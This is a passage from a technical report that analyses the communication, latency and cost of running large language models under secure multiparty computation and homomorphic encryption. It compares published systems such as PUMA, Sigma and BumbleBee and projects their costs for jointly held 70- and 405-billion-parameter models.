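Communication grows as L·d when the prompt length is fixed. Traffic from the attention scores also grows with the square of the prompt length. In the curve fitted to BERT-base, it exceeds all other traffic at about 460 tokens, just below the model's limit of 512. Modern language models accept prompts hundreds of times longer, so the attention scores would make up almost all of the traffic for the longest prompts.

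The parties keep their shares of earlier tokens' keys and values, which together are called the KV cache. Storing the cache requires no messages. In LLaMA-7B, one set of 64-bit shares takes about 2 MB per token, and a party with replicated shares stores twice that. With the cache, the work for each new token grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically.

The parties still need to compare the new query with every stored key. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 scores for every earlier token. If each score takes 1 kilobyte of traffic, as it seems to in BERT-base, 1,000 earlier tokens add about 1 GB of traffic for each new token. All the Llama models in the table above use heads that are 128 numbers wide, so the number of scores also grows with L·d. With the same amount of earlier text, attention would take 5 times as much traffic in the 70-billion-parameter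 model as in LLaMA-7B, and 16 times as much in the largest model.

An obvious solution is to remove tokens that no longer matter from the cache. Ordinary language-model software already does this, but it is harder with shares because the parties have to rank secret numbers to decide what to remove. If they rank the whole cache for every new token, the comparisons can require as much communication as the softmax work that removing tokens was meant to avoid.

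*MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) limits this communication. After processing the prompt, the parties permanently delete the tokens that received little attention. For each new token, they then select a small part of what remains. To reduce the communication this selection needs, they group similar keys, compare the query with the groups instead of individual keys, and reuse the selection in neighbouring layers. *MPCache* reports 3.4 to 8.4 times less traffic during generation, depending on the length of the text. The method may delete a detail that seems unimportant at first but that a later question depends on. It works on activations, so it could be used whether the weights are public or secret-shared.

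### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several sets of matrices, called experts, and a small network called a gate selects one or a few of them for each token. Designers can therefore make the model larger by adding experts without much increase in the work per token. The same saving could help a shared model, but the choice of expert depends on the token, so a party that sees the choice learns something about the prompt. Running every expert and discarding the unneeded results is a simple and safe solution, but it removes the saving.

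*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method for a server that holds all the experts' weights unencrypted and a client that holds the prompt. The two parties hold the gate's choice as a list of secret-shared bits, with a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for each of the others. The client encrypts its shares of the bits with homomorphic encryption, and the server multiplies each expert's weights by the matching encrypted bit and adds up the results. This gives the server an encrypted copy of the chosen expert's weights without revealing which expert they came from. The server then multiplies the encrypted activations by these encrypted weights, so the parties run only one expert.

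Multiplying two encrypted values takes more work than multiplying an encrypted value by a known weight, and each layer needs three matrix products of two encrypted values. Shen and colleagues argue that this extra work is fixed, while the work of running every expert grows with the number of experts. They report 1.8 to 7.1 times less traffic than the best earlier protocols. When they made a model 63 times larger, it took 15.2 times as long to run. Their experiments select one expert per token, but many current models use several.

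*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) hides the choice of experts by having every expert process the same number of tokens, so an expert's workload reveals nothing about the prompt. If the gate sends too many tokens to one expert, the system keeps only those with the highest gate scores for that expert, which can slightly reduce accuracy. Zhou, Xu and colleagues report 2.9 to 4.3 times less traffic than a system that runs every expert on every token. Their largest model has 16.4 billion parameters, about 2.8 billion of which are active for each token.

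For joint custody, where the weights are in shares, replicated sharing offers another way to hide the expert. Suppose a layer has eight experts with first matrices W₁ to W₈, the token's activations are x, and the secret bits are t₁ to t₈. The parties first multiply x by each bit, then compute

W₁(t₁x) + W₂(t₂x) + … + W₈(t₈x).

Seven of the eight terms are zero, so the sum is the chosen expert's output. The parties can compute it as one wide matrix product. Each party adds up its own terms before sending anything, so this product needs no more traffic than a single expert's would. The extra traffic comes from multiplying x by the bits. With a width of 4,096, this takes 32,768 multiplications and about 0.8 MB of traffic per layer. The parties can repeat this step with the activations entering the expert's second matrix, and they apply the activation function only once.

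This saves messages but not computation, because each party still has to multiply by its shares of all eight experts' weights. Many of the largest open models have hundreds of experts, so each party's local computation would be far greater than in ordinary use.

### What theory allows

Some of this communication is unavoidable if security has to hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power, as it does for Shamir shares in storage. *Communication Lower Bounds for Statistically Secure MPC, with or without Preprocessing* (Damgård, Larsen and Nielsen, 2019) treats a computation as a circuit of simple operations called gates. It proves that for any number of gates g, there is a circuit that n parties can't compute securely without sending a number of bits proportional to n·g. This holds for semi-honest parties, even if they prepare random values in advance.

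The result applies when the collusion threshold is as high as the setting allows, which is just under half the parties without advance preparation, or all but one with it. If an honest-majority system accepts a threshold well below half, the parties can pack several secrets into each sharing and reduce the traffic per gate, but a smaller coalition can then rebuild the weights.

Damgård, Larsen and Nielsen prove that some circuits require this much communication, but not that all do. Matrix products need less, because the parties can multiply by d² secret weights while sending only about d numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't set a minimum of 107 GB per token, or any other specific figure, for LLaMA-7B. Comparisons and activation functions are more like the circuits in the theorem, because each activation needs its own sequence of operations, and all known protocols with unconditional security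 send messages for most of those operations.

Protocols can communicate less if they only have to resist an adversary with realistic computing power. With homomorphic encryption, the client can send an encrypted prompt and get back an encrypted answer, so the traffic depends on the size of the input and output, not the number of layers. For joint custody, the developer would also encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among the parties, who would have to cooperate to decrypt each answer. Multiplying by a weight would then mean multiplying two encrypted values, an operation Shen and colleagues try to use as little as possible. Each multiplication also adds noise to the encrypted values, and removing it requires a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

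In homomorphic secret sharing, a related method, each party computes on its own shares without sending anything, and the parties' results add up to the answer. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai showed in 2016 that two parties can do this for a limited class of programs under a standard cryptographic assumption. For more general circuits, their method still needs messages, but the traffic grows slightly more slowly than the number of gates. However, each multiplication takes operations like those in a digital signature instead of a single processor instruction. LLaMA-7B needs about 6.7 billion multiplications by weights for each token, so a party that could do a million of these slower multiplications per second would spend almost two hours on one token.

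## Network delay, distance and the number of parties

Traffic is only part of what slows a shared model down. At many steps a party can't continue until messages arrive from the others, and the wait depends on how far apart they are. The time for each token is roughly

time per token = rounds × round-trip time + bytes ÷ bandwidth + computation.

Round-trip time is how long a message and its reply take together, about 70 milliseconds (ms) between New York and London. Bandwidth is the number of bytes a link carries per second. Suppose a model has 80 layers, like Llama 2 70B, and assume each layer takes 30 rounds. Parties with a 70 ms round-trip time would then wait 80 × 30 × 0.07 = 168 seconds for every token. Sending 1 GB per token over a link that carries 1 GB per second would add only one second, so a faster link would hardly help.

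The formula can overstate the wait by up to a factor of two, because a round takes only the one-way delay when two parties send their messages at the same time.

### Rounds per layer

Huang and colleagues' published results give a better figure than the assumed 30 round trips per layer. They timed BERT-Base, which has 12 layers, on networks that differ only in round-trip time. With function secret sharing (FSS), one input of 128 tokens takes 1.3 seconds when the round-trip time is 0.02 ms and 33 seconds when it is 70 ms. Dividing the difference by 70 ms gives about 450 round trips, or 38 per layer. With the older method of converting shares into bits, the time rises from 5.2 to 182 seconds, which implies about 210 round trips per layer. The same calculation for BERT-Tiny, which has two layers, gives 38 round trips per layer with FSS and about 230 with the older method.

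At these rates, the network delay for an 80-layer model with parties 70 ms apart would be 213 seconds per token with FSS and almost 20 minutes per token with bit conversion. Large language models may need somewhat different numbers of rounds because their activation functions and normalisation differ from BERT's. Longer texts also add rounds. The parties find the largest attention score by comparing scores in pairs, then comparing the larger scores from each pair, and so on, so each doubling of the text adds a stage of comparisons in every layer.

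### One token at a time

Each new token depends on the previous one, and each layer on the layer before, so the delays add up. At 213 seconds per token, an answer of 100 tokens would take almost six hours. The prompt is much less of a problem because its tokens are all available at the start, so the parties can process them in a single pass.

Batching lets a service handle more queries because the parties can send the messages for many queries in the same round. Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 inputs together over a fast long-distance link raised BERT-Base's throughput 51-fold with bit conversion and 25-fold with FSS. But at the throughput they report for FSS, a batch takes about 171 seconds, so each client waits about five times as long as the 33 seconds for a single input. Including the offline phase reduces the FSS gain to 6.4-fold, because every query in the batch needs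 its own keys.

The parties can also work on other queries while they wait for messages, which keeps their processors busy but doesn't speed up any one answer. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. A small public model predicts the next few tokens, and the shared model checks all the predictions in one pass. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, the wait would fall from 213 to 71 seconds per token, which is still far too slow for conversation.

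### Delay, energy and money on five networks

Huang and colleagues compared three ways of computing on hidden data, using the same hardware for each:

- For bit conversion, they used an optimised version of CrypTen, the framework of Knott and colleagues.
- For FSS, they used Orca on image models and Sigma, the system of Gupta and colleagues, on language models.
- For homomorphic encryption, they used Cheddar on image models and NEXUS on language models.

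The image models were ResNet-20 (0.27 million weights) and ResNet-50 (25.6 million), and the language models were BERT-Tiny (4.4 million) and BERT-Base (110 million). Llama 2 70B has more than 600 times as many weights as BERT-Base, the largest of these. The server holds the unencrypted weights in the homomorphic systems, and the model provider holds them in Sigma, so the study compares speed and cost but doesn't test joint custody.

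The two MPC parties ran on one machine, and the researchers calculated the network delays from the number of rounds and the message size. They also had to estimate the homomorphic time for BERT-Base, because its largest layer didn't fit in their GPU's memory. The table gives the time in seconds for one 128-token input, with the total including the offline phase in brackets.

| Round-trip time | Bandwidth | FSS | Bit conversion | Homomorphic encryption |
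|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 50 GB/s | 1.3 (5.9) | 5.2 (5.3) | 149 |
| 0.02 ms | 1 GB/s | 2.3 (24) | 8.2 (9.1) | 149 |
| 70 ms | 50 GB/s | 33 (38) | 182 (183) | 149 |
| 70 ms | 1 GB/s | 34 (55) | 186 (187) | 149 |
| 70 ms | 70 MB/s | 47 (301) | 232 (243) | 149 |

At a delay of 70 ms, raising the bandwidth from 1 to 50 GB per second shortens the online phase of FSS by only one second. Bandwidth matters more in the offline phase, which consists mostly of sending keys. The times imply about 17 GB of keys for each input. On the slowest link, sending them makes FSS the slowest of the three methods overall, although it is the fastest online.

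Huang and colleagues also simulated what happens when the prepared keys run out. They used the slowest link and 200 jobs, each a batch of 128 images for ResNet-20, with a new job arriving every 10 seconds on average. The jobs needed about 3.8 TB of keys in total, and some waited more than 300 seconds when the parties had stored too few. Slow storage also reduced throughput. Reading BERT-Base's keys from a disk at 1 GB per second cut batch throughput to 12% of its online rate, though faster disks could remove nearly all of this slowdown.

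Preparing keys early doesn't reduce the cost of sending them. The study found that the cost of MPC in the cloud depends mainly on total traffic, because providers charge by the gigabyte. At the $0.02 per GB that Huang and colleagues use for fast links, the traffic implied by their timings would cost about 37 cents per BERT-Base input with FSS, nearly all of it for keys, and about 8 cents with bit conversion. The homomorphic computation would cost about 15 cents at their rate for a rented machine. Choosing FSS for its speed would therefore mean paying several times as much for traffic as with bit conversion.

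Bit conversion also used the least energy. Homomorphic encryption used the most in nearly every setting, but FSS used more on the slowest link. For the smaller models, MPC could waste nearly half its energy on processors waiting for messages. These estimates are based on the typical power use of each phase and leave out the energy used by the long-distance network.

Faster processors would help homomorphic encryption most, but it still didn't catch up with the online phase of FSS when Huang and colleagues assumed that computation improved 100 times as much as communication. Network delay will improve more slowly because it has a physical limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between Stockholm and Seoul, roughly 7,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 75 ms.

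### Distance against speed

Fast protocols work best when the parties' machines are in the same building, but the non-collusion assumption is more believable when they are far apart. Huang and colleagues therefore regard tests on local networks as optimistic and treat long-distance links as the normal case. In their figures, moving BERT-Base from the high-bandwidth local network to the long-distance network with the same bandwidth makes it 25 times slower with FSS and 35 times slower with bit conversion.

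In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real networks. They used CrypTen to run two image classifiers, with the weights split into additive shares, on three small machines rented from Amazon's cloud service. Each test processed one image at a time.

| Location of the three parties | Round-trip time | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.31 s | 6.2 s |
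| Different zones around Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.59 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Stockholm and Seoul | 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

Spreading the parties across three continents made LeNet about 270 times slower and ResNet-18 about 59 times slower. ResNet-18 slowed down less because it spends more time on computation, which doesn't depend on distance. The relative slowdown would have been larger on faster machines. The longest links also had much less bandwidth, so network delay doesn't account for all of the extra time.

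The round counts for BERT-Base suggest how much network delay an 80-layer language model would have at similar distances. The next table leaves out traffic and computation.

| Round-trip time | Wait per token, 38 round trips per layer | Wait per token, 210 round trips per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ms | 0.06 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.2 ms | 3.6 s | 20 s |
| 70 ms | 213 s | 20 minutes |
| 250 ms | 13 minutes | 70 minutes |

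One compromise is to use separate organisations with neighbouring data centres. In tests by Seo and colleagues, moving the parties to different zones around Stockholm slowed ResNet-18 by only 15%. But this leaves every share within reach of the same government, which would defeat the purpose of Forethought's nine-member proposal. Two of the proposed members, the United Kingdom and Australia, are about 17,000 kilometres apart, so even a straight fibre between them would have a round-trip time of 170 ms. If each layer needed 38 round trips across that distance, network delay would add more than eight minutes per token for an 80-layer model.

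Papers also use the term "wide-area network" for very different distances. Cheng and colleagues test their system, Mosformer, on a simulated wide-area network with a latency of 4 ms, whereas the latency in Huang and colleagues' study is 70 ms. If a protocol needs thousands of rounds, this difference matters more than most improvements in its design.

### What protection against malicious parties adds

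When parties might cheat, they have to check each other's work, which requires extra messages and often extra computation. Cheng and colleagues report that Privformer, an earlier three-party system that protects against cheating, took about five times as long as the semi-honest system Ditto on a standard Transformer. Comparisons were the main cause, taking about half of Privformer's running time on a local network and more than 80% on a slower one.

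Mosformer, which also uses replicated shares, reduces the number of rounds for these operations. A set of comparisons takes 18 rounds however many the servers carry out together, compared with 29 in Falcon, the system whose comparison method Privformer uses. An approximate reciprocal takes 42 rounds instead of 171. On the standard Transformer, Cheng and colleagues report these totals for the online phase, using their own reimplementation of Privformer and a version of Falcon to which they added softmax:

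| System | Rounds | Traffic | Time on local network | Time at 4 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privformer | 13,524 | 6.4 GB | 96 s | 216 s |
| Falcon with softmax | 62,934 | 2.7 GB | 63 s | 203 s |
| Mosformer | 5,278 | 1.5 GB | 18 s | 52 s |

At 70 ms per round, Mosformer's 5,278 rounds would take about six minutes in waiting alone.

Cheng and colleagues also report that Mosformer runs BERT and GPT-2 1.2 to 9 times as fast online as several semi-honest systems, including that of Dong and colleagues. The comparison doesn't show how much time protection against cheating adds. It leaves out Mosformer's offline phase, which took four to nine times as long as the online phase in a test of its lookup tables. Some of the speed also comes from using 16-bit and 32-bit numbers for the nonlinear steps, which cut the running time by about 30%, and a semi-honest system could use smaller numbers too.

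One short proof can check many multiplications, which reduces the overhead of checking. *One Proof to Rule Them All* (Brüggemann, Nof and Schneider, 2026) describes checks whose overhead grows more slowly than the computation they verify. Its protocol needed 1.8 times less communication than Asterisk, a 2024 protocol, and was 2.5 times as fast on a wide-area network. The overhead remains substantial when all but one party may be corrupt. In recent protocols for that setting, each party sends about two numbers per multiplication in the online phase if the others are semi-honest, and about five if they may be malicious.

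### More than three parties

Adding parties can slow a model down even when they all run on the same machine. Seo and colleagues used CrypTen to run a small image network with about a million weights on one laptop. Processing one image took 0.47 seconds with two parties, 1.2 with three, 1.8 with four and 3.3 with five. They attribute the increase to the protocol, although five parties sharing an eight-core laptop may also have competed for its resources. The protocol does require more work with each added party, because each extra share adds another addition to the bit-conversion circuit.

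Traffic can grow even faster if every party sends a message to every other. A common alternative for Shamir shares uses a coordinator. The parties multiply their shares locally, mask the results with a shared random number so that the coordinator can't see the product, and send them to the coordinator. It rebuilds the masked product, splits it into new shares and sends these back, and the parties remove the mask. Nine parties then send 16 messages instead of 72, but each multiplication takes a full round trip between the coordinator and the party farthest from it.

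Reducing this growth is harder when parties may be malicious. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor performance of earlier frameworks largely to nonlinear steps whose traffic grows with the square of the number of parties. In its system for language models, parties use short proofs to show that their hidden values are valid without revealing them. The paper claims that the system's traffic grows only in proportion to the number of parties, however complex the function, so tripling the parties would triple the traffic instead of multiplying it by nine. It reports running times up to 18.9 times shorter and traffic up to 103 times lower than in frameworks such as MP-SPDZ and MD-ML. These are best-case gains over slow general frameworks, so they don't show that a large model would run at a usable speed. The paper also claims a constant number of online rounds and low sensitivity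 to distance. If the number of rounds is constant for each operation instead of for the whole model, network delays will still add up over 80 layers.

The largest groups tested so far used semi-honest protocols and much smaller models. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use packed secret sharing, in which one Shamir polynomial holds several values. They tested groups of 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties on four image networks: MiniONN, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG16. They compared their protocols with LXY24, a 2024 system based on ordinary Shamir sharing, after replacing one step in LXY24 that leaked information. The experiments ran on 11 servers, so in the larger groups several parties shared a machine. The simulated wide-area network had a round-trip time of 40 ms and a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second.

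Packing reduced total traffic by up to 6.8 times and total running time by up to 1.8 times. Time fell less than traffic because packing doesn't remove any round trips, and the packed activation step takes four more rounds than the ordinary one. With 63 parties, LXY24 ran out of memory on VGG16, while the packed version finished. *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) reports similar gains over LXY24, with traffic reduced by 3.6 to 6.1 times and running time by 1.5 to 4.3 times on a wide-area network.

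Each extra value in a polynomial lowers the collusion threshold t by one. The results for VGG16 show the effect on traffic, including the offline phase:

| Parties | t | Values per polynomial | Traffic per party | Total traffic | Total for LXY24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 1.7 GB | 19 GB | 34 GB |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 GB | 25 GB | 34 GB |
| 21 | 3 | 8 | 0.9 GB | 18 GB | 67 GB |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 1.3 GB | 28 GB | 67 GB |
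| 31 | 3 | 13 | 0.7 GB | 20 GB | 99 GB |

If t stays at 3, going from 11 to 31 parties hardly changes the total traffic. But the four colluders needed to start learning about the weights are then a much smaller fraction of the group. With 21 parties, raising t from 3 to 7 increases the traffic by 57%.

Forethought's nine members could save little traffic this way. At t = 4, the highest threshold nine parties can use with the standard method, each polynomial can hold only one value. At t = 3, they could pack values in pairs, which saved about a quarter of the traffic in the 11-party test, but they would still have to wait for as many round trips between continents. Giving every member a veto (t = 8) would require Beaver triples for nine parties, on top of a wait of several minutes for each token.

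## What has been run on language models, and at what cost

Researchers have run only a few language models with 7 billion parameters or more under these protocols, and in most of those tests a single company held the weights. PUMA (Dong and colleagues) keeps the weights in shares among three parties. In Sigma (Gupta and colleagues), the model provider holds them, and in BumbleBee (Lu and colleagues, 2025) and NEXUS, a server does. BumbleBee is a two-party system that uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear steps, while NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption throughout.

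| System | Parameters | Who holds the weights | Hardware and network | Time | What the time leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 7 billion | Three parties, in shares | Three servers with 128 virtual CPUs each; 20 Gbit/s, 0.15 ms round trip | 200 s for one token after an 8-token prompt, 365 s for two | Splitting the weights beforehand |
| Sigma | 7 and 13 billion | The provider | GPUs on a local network | 23 s and 38 s per pass, probably over 128 tokens | Making and delivering 255 GB and 419 GB of keys |
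| BumbleBee | 7 billion | The server | CPUs | 832 s for one token after an 8-token prompt | Nothing substantial |
| NEXUS | 8 billion | The server | Four A100 GPUs | 52 s per token, averaged over 32 queries | The wait for the whole batch, about 28 minutes |

The times for Sigma, BumbleBee and NEXUS come from *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a 2026 review by Souvik Das, Ariful Azad and Nitesh Saxena. For LLaMA-7B, the review gives Sigma's time as 23 seconds, while Gupta and colleagues give 27. Sigma's prompt length, about 128 tokens, is an estimate from the size of its keys. According to Dong and colleagues, Sigma's dealer sends each party 16.69 GB of keys for a 128-token sentence in BERT-Base. LLaMA-7B has about 14 times BERT-Base's L·d (layers times width), which would mean about 237 GB for the same length, close to the published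 255 GB.

Sigma appears almost nine times as fast as PUMA when the time to deliver its keys is excluded. Sending the 255 GB of keys over a link of 9.4 gigabits per second takes more than three and a half minutes, bringing the total to about four minutes. Dong and colleagues make the same argument about BERT-Base, calculating that key delivery would add 53 seconds on their local network and 684 seconds on their slower one. However, a Sigma pass probably covers 16 times as many prompt tokens as PUMA's test did, so Sigma would have a large advantage on longer prompts.

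PUMA is the only system in the table that offers joint custody, and its outputs closely matched the ordinary model's. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 14.53 on 50 samples of 64 tokens each, compared with 14.59 for ordinary LLaMA-7B. Given the same prompt and the same random choices, both versions produced identical text for more than 20 tokens.

Dong and colleagues recommend placing the parties with different cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they tested LLaMA-7B in a less realistic setup, on three Alibaba servers 0.15 ms apart. If PUMA needs about as many communication rounds per layer as bit conversion did in BERT-Base, each token would take almost eight minutes longer with the parties 70 ms apart.

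### Five minutes, 200 seconds or 164

The "five minutes" in the title of the PUMA paper is a rounded upper limit. The 2023 preprint by Dong and colleagues gives "around 5 minutes" for one token, and the 2025 journal version gives less than five. The journal version reports measured times of 122 seconds for one token from a four-token prompt, 200 seconds for one token from an eight-token prompt, and 365 seconds for two tokens from an eight-token prompt. Das, Azad and Saxena use 164 seconds as PUMA's time per token, which is the difference between the last two times before rounding. This figure covers only the second token and excludes the time spent processing the prompt.

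This figure applies only to very short texts. PUMA's times, like its traffic, suggest that it ran all nine tokens through the model again to produce the second new one. Four extra prompt tokens added 78 seconds, or about 20 seconds each, so nine tokens would take about 176 seconds. A version that reused stored keys and values might need only about 20 seconds for each new token. Without this reuse, each new token would take longer than the one before.

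Sending PUMA's 2.1 GB of traffic at 20 gigabits per second takes less than a second, and several thousand round trips of 0.15 ms add about another second. Processing inside the servers must therefore account for nearly all of the 164 seconds, so better software and faster chips could make PUMA much faster as long as the parties stay close together.

BumbleBee's 832 seconds is just under 14 minutes, which agrees with the "more than 13 minutes" that Dong and colleagues give for an eight-token prompt. A figure of 8 minutes also circulates. It might come from a different software version or different machines, but neither work reports such a result, so 14 minutes is better supported.

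When other researchers tested BumbleBee for *FuseFSS*, it took about 290 seconds on CPUs to process 128 tokens with BERT, and about the same with GPT-2. Their attempt to run the secure version on a GPU failed while the software was compiling the model, although the ordinary version ran on the same GPU.

### One comparable pair in 1,891

Das, Azad and Saxena asked how many published results can be compared directly. They collected 62 systems for private Transformer inference from 2022 to July 2026, recorded the conditions of each test, and compared every pair of systems on eight points: what the system protects, the parties and possible attackers, the type of model, how closely the secure version follows the original, which costs were counted, whether those costs were averaged over a batch, the network, and whether enough detail was reported.

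Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, only 395 ran the same type of model, and 277 of these also matched in how faithfully they reproduced it. Also requiring the same attackers, protection and cost accounting left 58 pairs, and requiring a match on all eight points left only NEXUS and Euston, a 2026 system. That pair matched because one team reimplemented the other's work, but the two papers still differ on whether the total time includes the client's own preparation.

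Another 92 pairs might be comparable, but the papers omit the details needed to tell. If all 92 were, the number of comparable pairs would rise from 1 to 93, still less than 5% of the total.

The most common conflict, found in 1,422 pairs, was over the parties and attackers. This matters for joint custody because a system for three outside operators solves a different problem from a system for a company and its customer. The review counts 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both the input and the model, but these include Sigma and BumbleBee, where one party has all the weights. Fifty-five systems assume semi-honest parties, and only four protect against malicious ones.

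Das, Azad and Saxena extracted the data by hand and checked it with a language model, which read each paper without access to their entries. The model agreed with them on 70% of the factual entries. Agreement was 87% to 98% on the type of cryptography, the protection, the attackers and whether a test was end-to-end, but only 16% on whether a paper reported its number of rounds. After rechecking the papers, they corrected 40 of 992 entries. Errors of this size probably don't change the finding that few pairs are comparable, since most pairs are ruled out by more than a missing detail.

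Their explanation of where speedups come from is less certain, because the language model agreed with only 60% of those labels. They conclude that better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers but was never the only cause, because every paper also changed something else, such as the model, the hardware, the batch size or the overheads it counted. A system that combined techniques from different papers therefore shouldn't be expected to achieve the product of their speedups.

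The review also tracks the largest dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) run under conventional cryptographic protection. The largest had 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron), 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (Sigma). The review lists no larger dense model since then. CryptoMoE's largest model has more than 13 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, so it doesn't count as dense. Ordinary public models had reached about a trillion parameters by 2025.

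### Projections for 70 and 405 billion parameters

To estimate the cost of larger models, Das, Azad and Saxena gathered 256 measurements from 20 systems. When a paper had results for several model sizes, they fitted the curve cost = k × P^β, where P is the number of parameters. For Sigma's running time, their projections imply a β of about 0.7, so a model ten times as large takes about five times as long. When a paper had only one result for a large model, they assumed that time grows in proportion to P and that traffic normally grows with the square root of P.

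| System | Published result | 70 billion | 405 billion | 500-token answer at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, keys already delivered | 23–38 s per pass | 115 s | 384 s | 16 hours |
| PUMA, each further token | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h | 9 days |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h | 48 days |
| NEXUS, one query at a time | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h | 83 days |

The last column multiplies the projected time per token by 500. The NEXUS batch figure of 7.6 minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model is an average over 32 queries, so each client would still wait about four hours for a token.

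Sigma's row is also too favourable, because its time for a whole pass assumes that the parties already have the keys. The keys for one pass would grow to about 1.4 TB at 70 billion parameters and 4.9 TB at 405 billion. The review estimates that delivering 1.4 TB over a local network would take about 20 minutes. If the parties had no keys in reserve, the pass would take about 22 minutes instead of two, and Sigma would be only slightly faster than PUMA.

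The projections probably overstate PUMA's traffic, because they scale it with parameter count instead of L·d. They give 21 GB per token at 70 billion parameters and 119 GB at 405 billion, compared with about 10 GB and 33 GB under the L·d rule. The difference hardly affects the projected times on a fast network, where sending 21 GB takes less than ten seconds of the projected 27 minutes. But on a link of 100 megabits per second, 21 GB takes 28 minutes and 10 GB takes about 14.

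The researchers tested the method by fitting Sigma's curve to its three smaller models and predicting the time for the 13-billion-parameter model, which came within 7.7% of the measured time. That is encouraging, but 13 billion is less than twice the size of the next model down, while 405 billion is 31 times the largest model anyone measured. For systems with a single large result, the researchers also varied β between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives PUMA a time of about 17 to 43 minutes per token at 70 billion parameters. A larger model could also exceed a server's memory or require the protocol to use bigger numbers, and a smooth curve would not predict either.

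All these times are for fast local networks, apart from NEXUS, which exchanges few messages. Network delay between distant organisations would add several minutes per token.

### From tokens to answers

At 164 seconds per token, PUMA would take about 23 hours to write a 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, with a 7-billion-parameter model. At the projected 27 minutes per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would take just over nine days. Ordinary software on a single GPU machine runs a model of that size at tens of milliseconds per token, so the same answer takes perhaps 15 seconds. The review estimates that secure inference with a 70-billion-parameter model has an overhead of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

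The estimate of 23 hours assumes that every token takes as long as the second one did. If PUMA reprocessed the whole text each time, at about 18 seconds for each token already in it, the answer would take up to 27 days. If it stored keys and values instead, the answer would take about two and a half hours at the same rate, plus extra time for attention as the text grew. Storing them is a software feature that ordinary language models have had for years, so PUMA's published speed is a poor guide to what three-party sharing could achieve.

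Larger models and longer outputs make the waits impractically long. If PUMA's time grows in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need six and a half hours per token, or about 135 days for a page. Many models of that size are mixtures of experts, a design that reduces computation, but secret-sharing the weights can cancel most of that reduction. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can produce tens of thousands of tokens. At 27 minutes per token, 20,000 tokens would take just over a year.

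Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite overheads of hundreds of seconds per token as a reason to run models inside trusted hardware instead of using cryptographic inference for such tasks. PUMA and BumbleBee have overheads of that size, but Sigma does only when the time its keys require is included.

### How much faster it could get

Rapid progress since 2022 gives some reason for optimism. Dong and colleagues estimate that PUMA is more than 15 times as fast as Iron and sends about a seventh of the data, although PUMA uses three parties and Iron uses two. They conclude that smaller number formats and GPUs could cut the time for secure inference on large models to seconds.

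The timings make secret-shared inference plausible for neighbouring machines. If GPUs reduced PUMA's processing time to almost nothing, each LLaMA-7B token would still take about two seconds because of traffic and round trips. A similar calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers and 10 GB of traffic per token, gives about seven seconds per token, or about an hour for a 500-token answer. Nobody has built such a system, and the estimate assumes that parties can process secret-shared numbers as fast as they can send them.

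Pentyala and colleagues explain why GPUs don't deliver all of this. A GPU speeds up the computation but doesn't remove the rounds of communication or the data the parties must send. Secure protocols also consist of many small operations, and starting each one on a GPU takes several microseconds. The arithmetic must be exact because a single rounding error in a share changes the secret, so parties can't simply use the fast approximate arithmetic of ordinary AI software. GPU memory is also limited to tens of gigabytes, while the keys and other prepared material that Pentyala and colleagues needed for 100,000 drug-screening samples exceeded a terabyte. Sigma's keys for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter model take up 255 GB, which would not fit either, so the parties would have to load them gradually.

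GPUs also do nothing about network delay, so answers at seconds per token would be possible only if the parties' machines were close together.

Small models are already practical for some uses. A BERT-sized classifier can return a result in a second or two on a fast network once its keys are in place, and researchers may find ways to make small models more capable. But the proposals for joint control of AI mostly concern the most capable models, which are also the largest.

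A stronger argument is that some questions justify a long wait. Suppose several governments share a 70-billion-parameter model and use it once a week to classify a document as dangerous or safe. The answer is one token, so the parties need only one pass. Based on the projections for Sigma, they could deliver the keys and finish the pass in under half an hour. For a 405-billion-parameter model, delivering the 4.9 TB of keys would take about 70 minutes and the pass another six or seven.

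This works only for short documents and immediate verdicts. At 7 billion parameters, Sigma's keys come to about 2 GB per prompt token, so a 10,000-token document would need more than 20 TB, because attention computation grows with the square of the length. A model that has to answer in one token also can't reason in writing first, which is how current models get many of their best results.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for language-model services and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own, so anyone who wants secure inference has to persuade the company that runs the model. It also found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

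### Speed from a changed model or a weaker guarantee

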